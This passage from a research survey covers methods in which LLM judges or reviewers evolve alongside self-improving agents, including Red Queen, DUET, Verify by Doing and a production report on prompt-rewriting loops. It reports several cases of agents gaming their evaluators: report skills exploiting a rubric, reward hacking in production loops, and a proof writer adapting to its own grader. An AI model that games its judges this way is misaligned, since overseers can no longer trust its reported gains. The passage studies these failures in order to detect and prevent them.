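The second writer took about five times as many tokens to find, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% and took about as many tokens to find as the fixed-judge writer. The improvement doesn't depend on the reviewer that evolved alongside the writer, because the other three reviewers also accepted more papers. However, the four reviewers clearly apply different standards, since their acceptance rates for the same papers range from 5% to 86%. No human read any of the papers, so they may have become more convincing to LLMs without becoming better science.

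A fixed judge can stop being useful to the search. In a separate test, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, which left no differences to select on. When reviewers were replaced during the search, the last one accepted about 90%.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct the reviewers' bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the Red Queen search, when a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted became extra test cases, and new reviewers earned credit for rejecting them, whether the papers were good or bad. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Nobody had labelled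 the AI-written papers, though, so the similar acceptance rates don't show that its verdicts on them were right.

### A metric grown from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with only ten reference items. They build a metric from small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw in an output. An evolutionary search tries different combinations of detectors, favouring those that agree with the ten items, and also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs to guide the metric. They then audit the result against a held-out anchor that the search never reads. The metric evolves alongside the agent's library of skills.

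Ten items are very few for such a search. A metric that is right 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of agreeing with all ten, but if a search tries 50 such metrics with independent errors, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. The held-out anchor can expose a metric that agreed by luck.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on code generation, database queries and report writing. The agents' held-out improvement was 88 to 110% of what the same skill loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the anchor-based safeguards, the metric degenerated into an uninformative detector.

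The report-writing skills also evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs it decided. This is a practical reason to use one judge for selection and another for reporting, although the 77% figure still depends on a judge's opinion.

### Evolving a judge without labels

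*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rewriting the judge without labels. An agent works on a batch of tasks, and a judge inspects the results and writes a score and comments. An updating LLM then revises the judge's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the agent's in even-numbered rounds. The updating LLM reads the comments, checks them against the files the agent produced, and can search the web for good practices. A labelled validation set determines when to stop and which versions to keep, but a variant with a fixed number of rounds and no validation set performed about as well.

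The table compares DUET with GEPA, which used the initial judge throughout. The agent's figures are scores out of 100 on each benchmark's own measure. The judge's figures are the percentages of output pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the benchmark's evaluator, with ties counting as half.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Agent with GEPA | Agent with DUET | Initial judge | Judge with DUET |
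|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Professional spreadsheets | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The agent did better with DUET on every benchmark, but a better judge can't fully explain this. In customer service, the agent gained 9 points while the judge barely changed. On financial questions, Gao, Pal and colleagues also tried choosing tasks in a fixed order instead of favouring those whose scores had recently changed. The judge's agreement then fell to 62.7%, below where it had started, yet the agent still reached 95.9. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the updating LLM learned from the agent's work. Similarly, in DarwinTOD, the content of the rewrites mattered more than choosing among them by score.

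DUET also has no human ratings of its results. An LLM judge gives the final score on financial questions. The customer service benchmark instead checks whether the agent completed the task, so the 9-point gain there is more convincing.

The method in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels and starts afresh for each task. An agent makes two attempts in each of three rounds. A judge inspects the files and software state that each attempt leaves behind, for example by reading a spreadsheet's cells instead of checking only its headings. An editor then proposes changes to the agent's instructions, the judge's instructions, or both.

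A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the old and new judges' reports on the same attempts. The new judge replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers the new judge's report in both orders of presentation. The method keeps the new agent instructions only if the attempt they produced is selected. An older attempt can still become the final output.

Lin, Chen and colleagues tested the method on 600 office-automation tasks and 97 banking tasks. They used the benchmarks' own checks to determine whether each task was complete. The table gives average pass rates over three runs.

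| Method | Office automation (%) | Banking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial judge | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Verify by Doing without active inspection | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| Verify by Doing with a judge that doesn't change | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 |
| Search that uses the benchmark's scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

Letting the judge change added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Inspecting the results added somewhat more. Using correct scores instead of the method's own judgements still gave results 6 to 7 points higher (last row).

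An adaptation of the Red Queen method scored 33.7% and 41.2% on the same tasks. This isn't a fair test of the original method, because Lin, Chen and colleagues replaced its labelled anchor with observations from the task.

### Judge and label errors in production

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The report lists eleven kinds of failure, some caused by the judge and others by the software or labels around it. It isn't a controlled experiment and can't show how common each failure is.

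Some of the judge's errors were serious. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used, while a human expert gave the program 1. It praised another program's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. It also marked the agent wrong for flagging an illegal 36-month term in a contract that also contained a stray semicolon.

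The labels could be wrong too. Because of a bug, the software that imported human reviews labeled some contracts compliant even though the reviewers had described violations. One of these contracts lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but its answer was scored as wrong because it contradicted the label, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Some scores also rose because of reward hacking, in which agents or rewrites exploited the evaluation.

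Wahi therefore used checks that don't depend on an LLM's opinion to make the final decision about each rewrite. Before an LLM reviewer sees a rewrite, a program checks that it makes only a few changes, contains no forbidden instructions and keeps the output format. The reviewer can't overrule a rejection. If the reviewer also approves, the loop applies the rewrite, runs the test cases again and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. Test suites can also include a case with an impossible reference answer, so that a perfect score signals a fault in the evaluation.

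In about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The LLM reviewer had approved six of them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But the pass rate rises when the agent learns to agree with a wrong label, so a rule that relies on the pass rate can't catch the error, and someone has to examine the labels.

Wahi also tried to improve the judge of code quality. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric did not help. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 code directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). That was only three more than with the original rubric.

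### Problems with anchors and second judges

A search can overfit an anchor just as it can overfit any other selection set. The judge of code quality reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories that Wahi used to tune it, but 51.9% on all 54. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since a model labelled the other 39 directories.

Iacob and colleagues prove that if every judge's estimated score is within η of its exact score on the anchor, a replacement judge can be at most 2η worse than the old one. The guarantee doesn't extend to new cases, where the anchor's sampling error also matters. Suppose one judge is truly 5 points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 15% of cases. On 100 anchor cases, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the worse judge scores higher about one time in ten. The risk grows with the number of competing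 judges.

An anchor can also differ from the cases the judge evaluates during the search. On DeepSWE, the first three replacements raised the reviewer's cautious score from 0.03 to 0.22, yet those reviewers still accepted almost every failing patch. The paper reviewers had a similar weakness, because their original anchor contained no AI-written papers. Adding recent outputs to the anchor would help only if someone labels them correctly.

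Scoring the final results with a separate judge can reveal that an agent has adapted to the judge that selected it. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues evolved a writer of mathematical proofs together with a grader anchored to human grades. That grader scored the evolved writer nearly 0.9 points out of 7 above a human-designed system. Two other graders scored it slightly below that system, at 4.03 against 4.08. The test used only 20 problems, but the difference suggests that the evolved writer's lead came from adapting to its own grader.

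A second judge can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the first, so even the smaller gain that Rao and Callison-Burch measured with a second grader may be too high.

Checking also uses most of the tokens. In one of Wahi's 100-case runs, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, writing a change and reviewing it used about 15,000. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen search used 587 million tokens before it created its best coder, compared with 429 million for the search without an evolving reviewer. Rescoring accounts for only part of that difference, because the two searches also explored different candidates.

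### How much labelling remains

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret results and remove unproductive rules, as Ren and colleagues recount. The newer methods need less supervision during the search, but most still use labels.

| Method | Labels available to the search | Who or what provides them |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen, papers | 200 papers | Past accept or reject decisions |
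| Red Queen, proofs | 200 proofs | Human graders |
| Red Queen, DeepSWE reviewer | 170 patches | Program tests |
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | 10 items, plus a held-out anchor for the audit | Reference set |
| DUET | A validation set, which is optional | Benchmark evaluators |
| Verify by Doing | None | The files and software state serve as evidence |
| Wahi's loops | 9 to 100 cases per suite | Mostly human contract reviewers |

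The Red Queen experiments on papers and proofs used half of the labelled cases to guide the edits and the other half to choose the judges. The experiments required no new human work because the labels already existed, but a developer with an unusual task would have to create labels.

The table leaves out the cases needed to measure the final agent. These must be new to both the agent and the judge. There must also be enough of them, since even the 64-item audit described earlier was too small to detect gains of a few points. DUET and Verify by Doing can run without labels, but both still needed the benchmarks' evaluators to measure whether the agents had improved.
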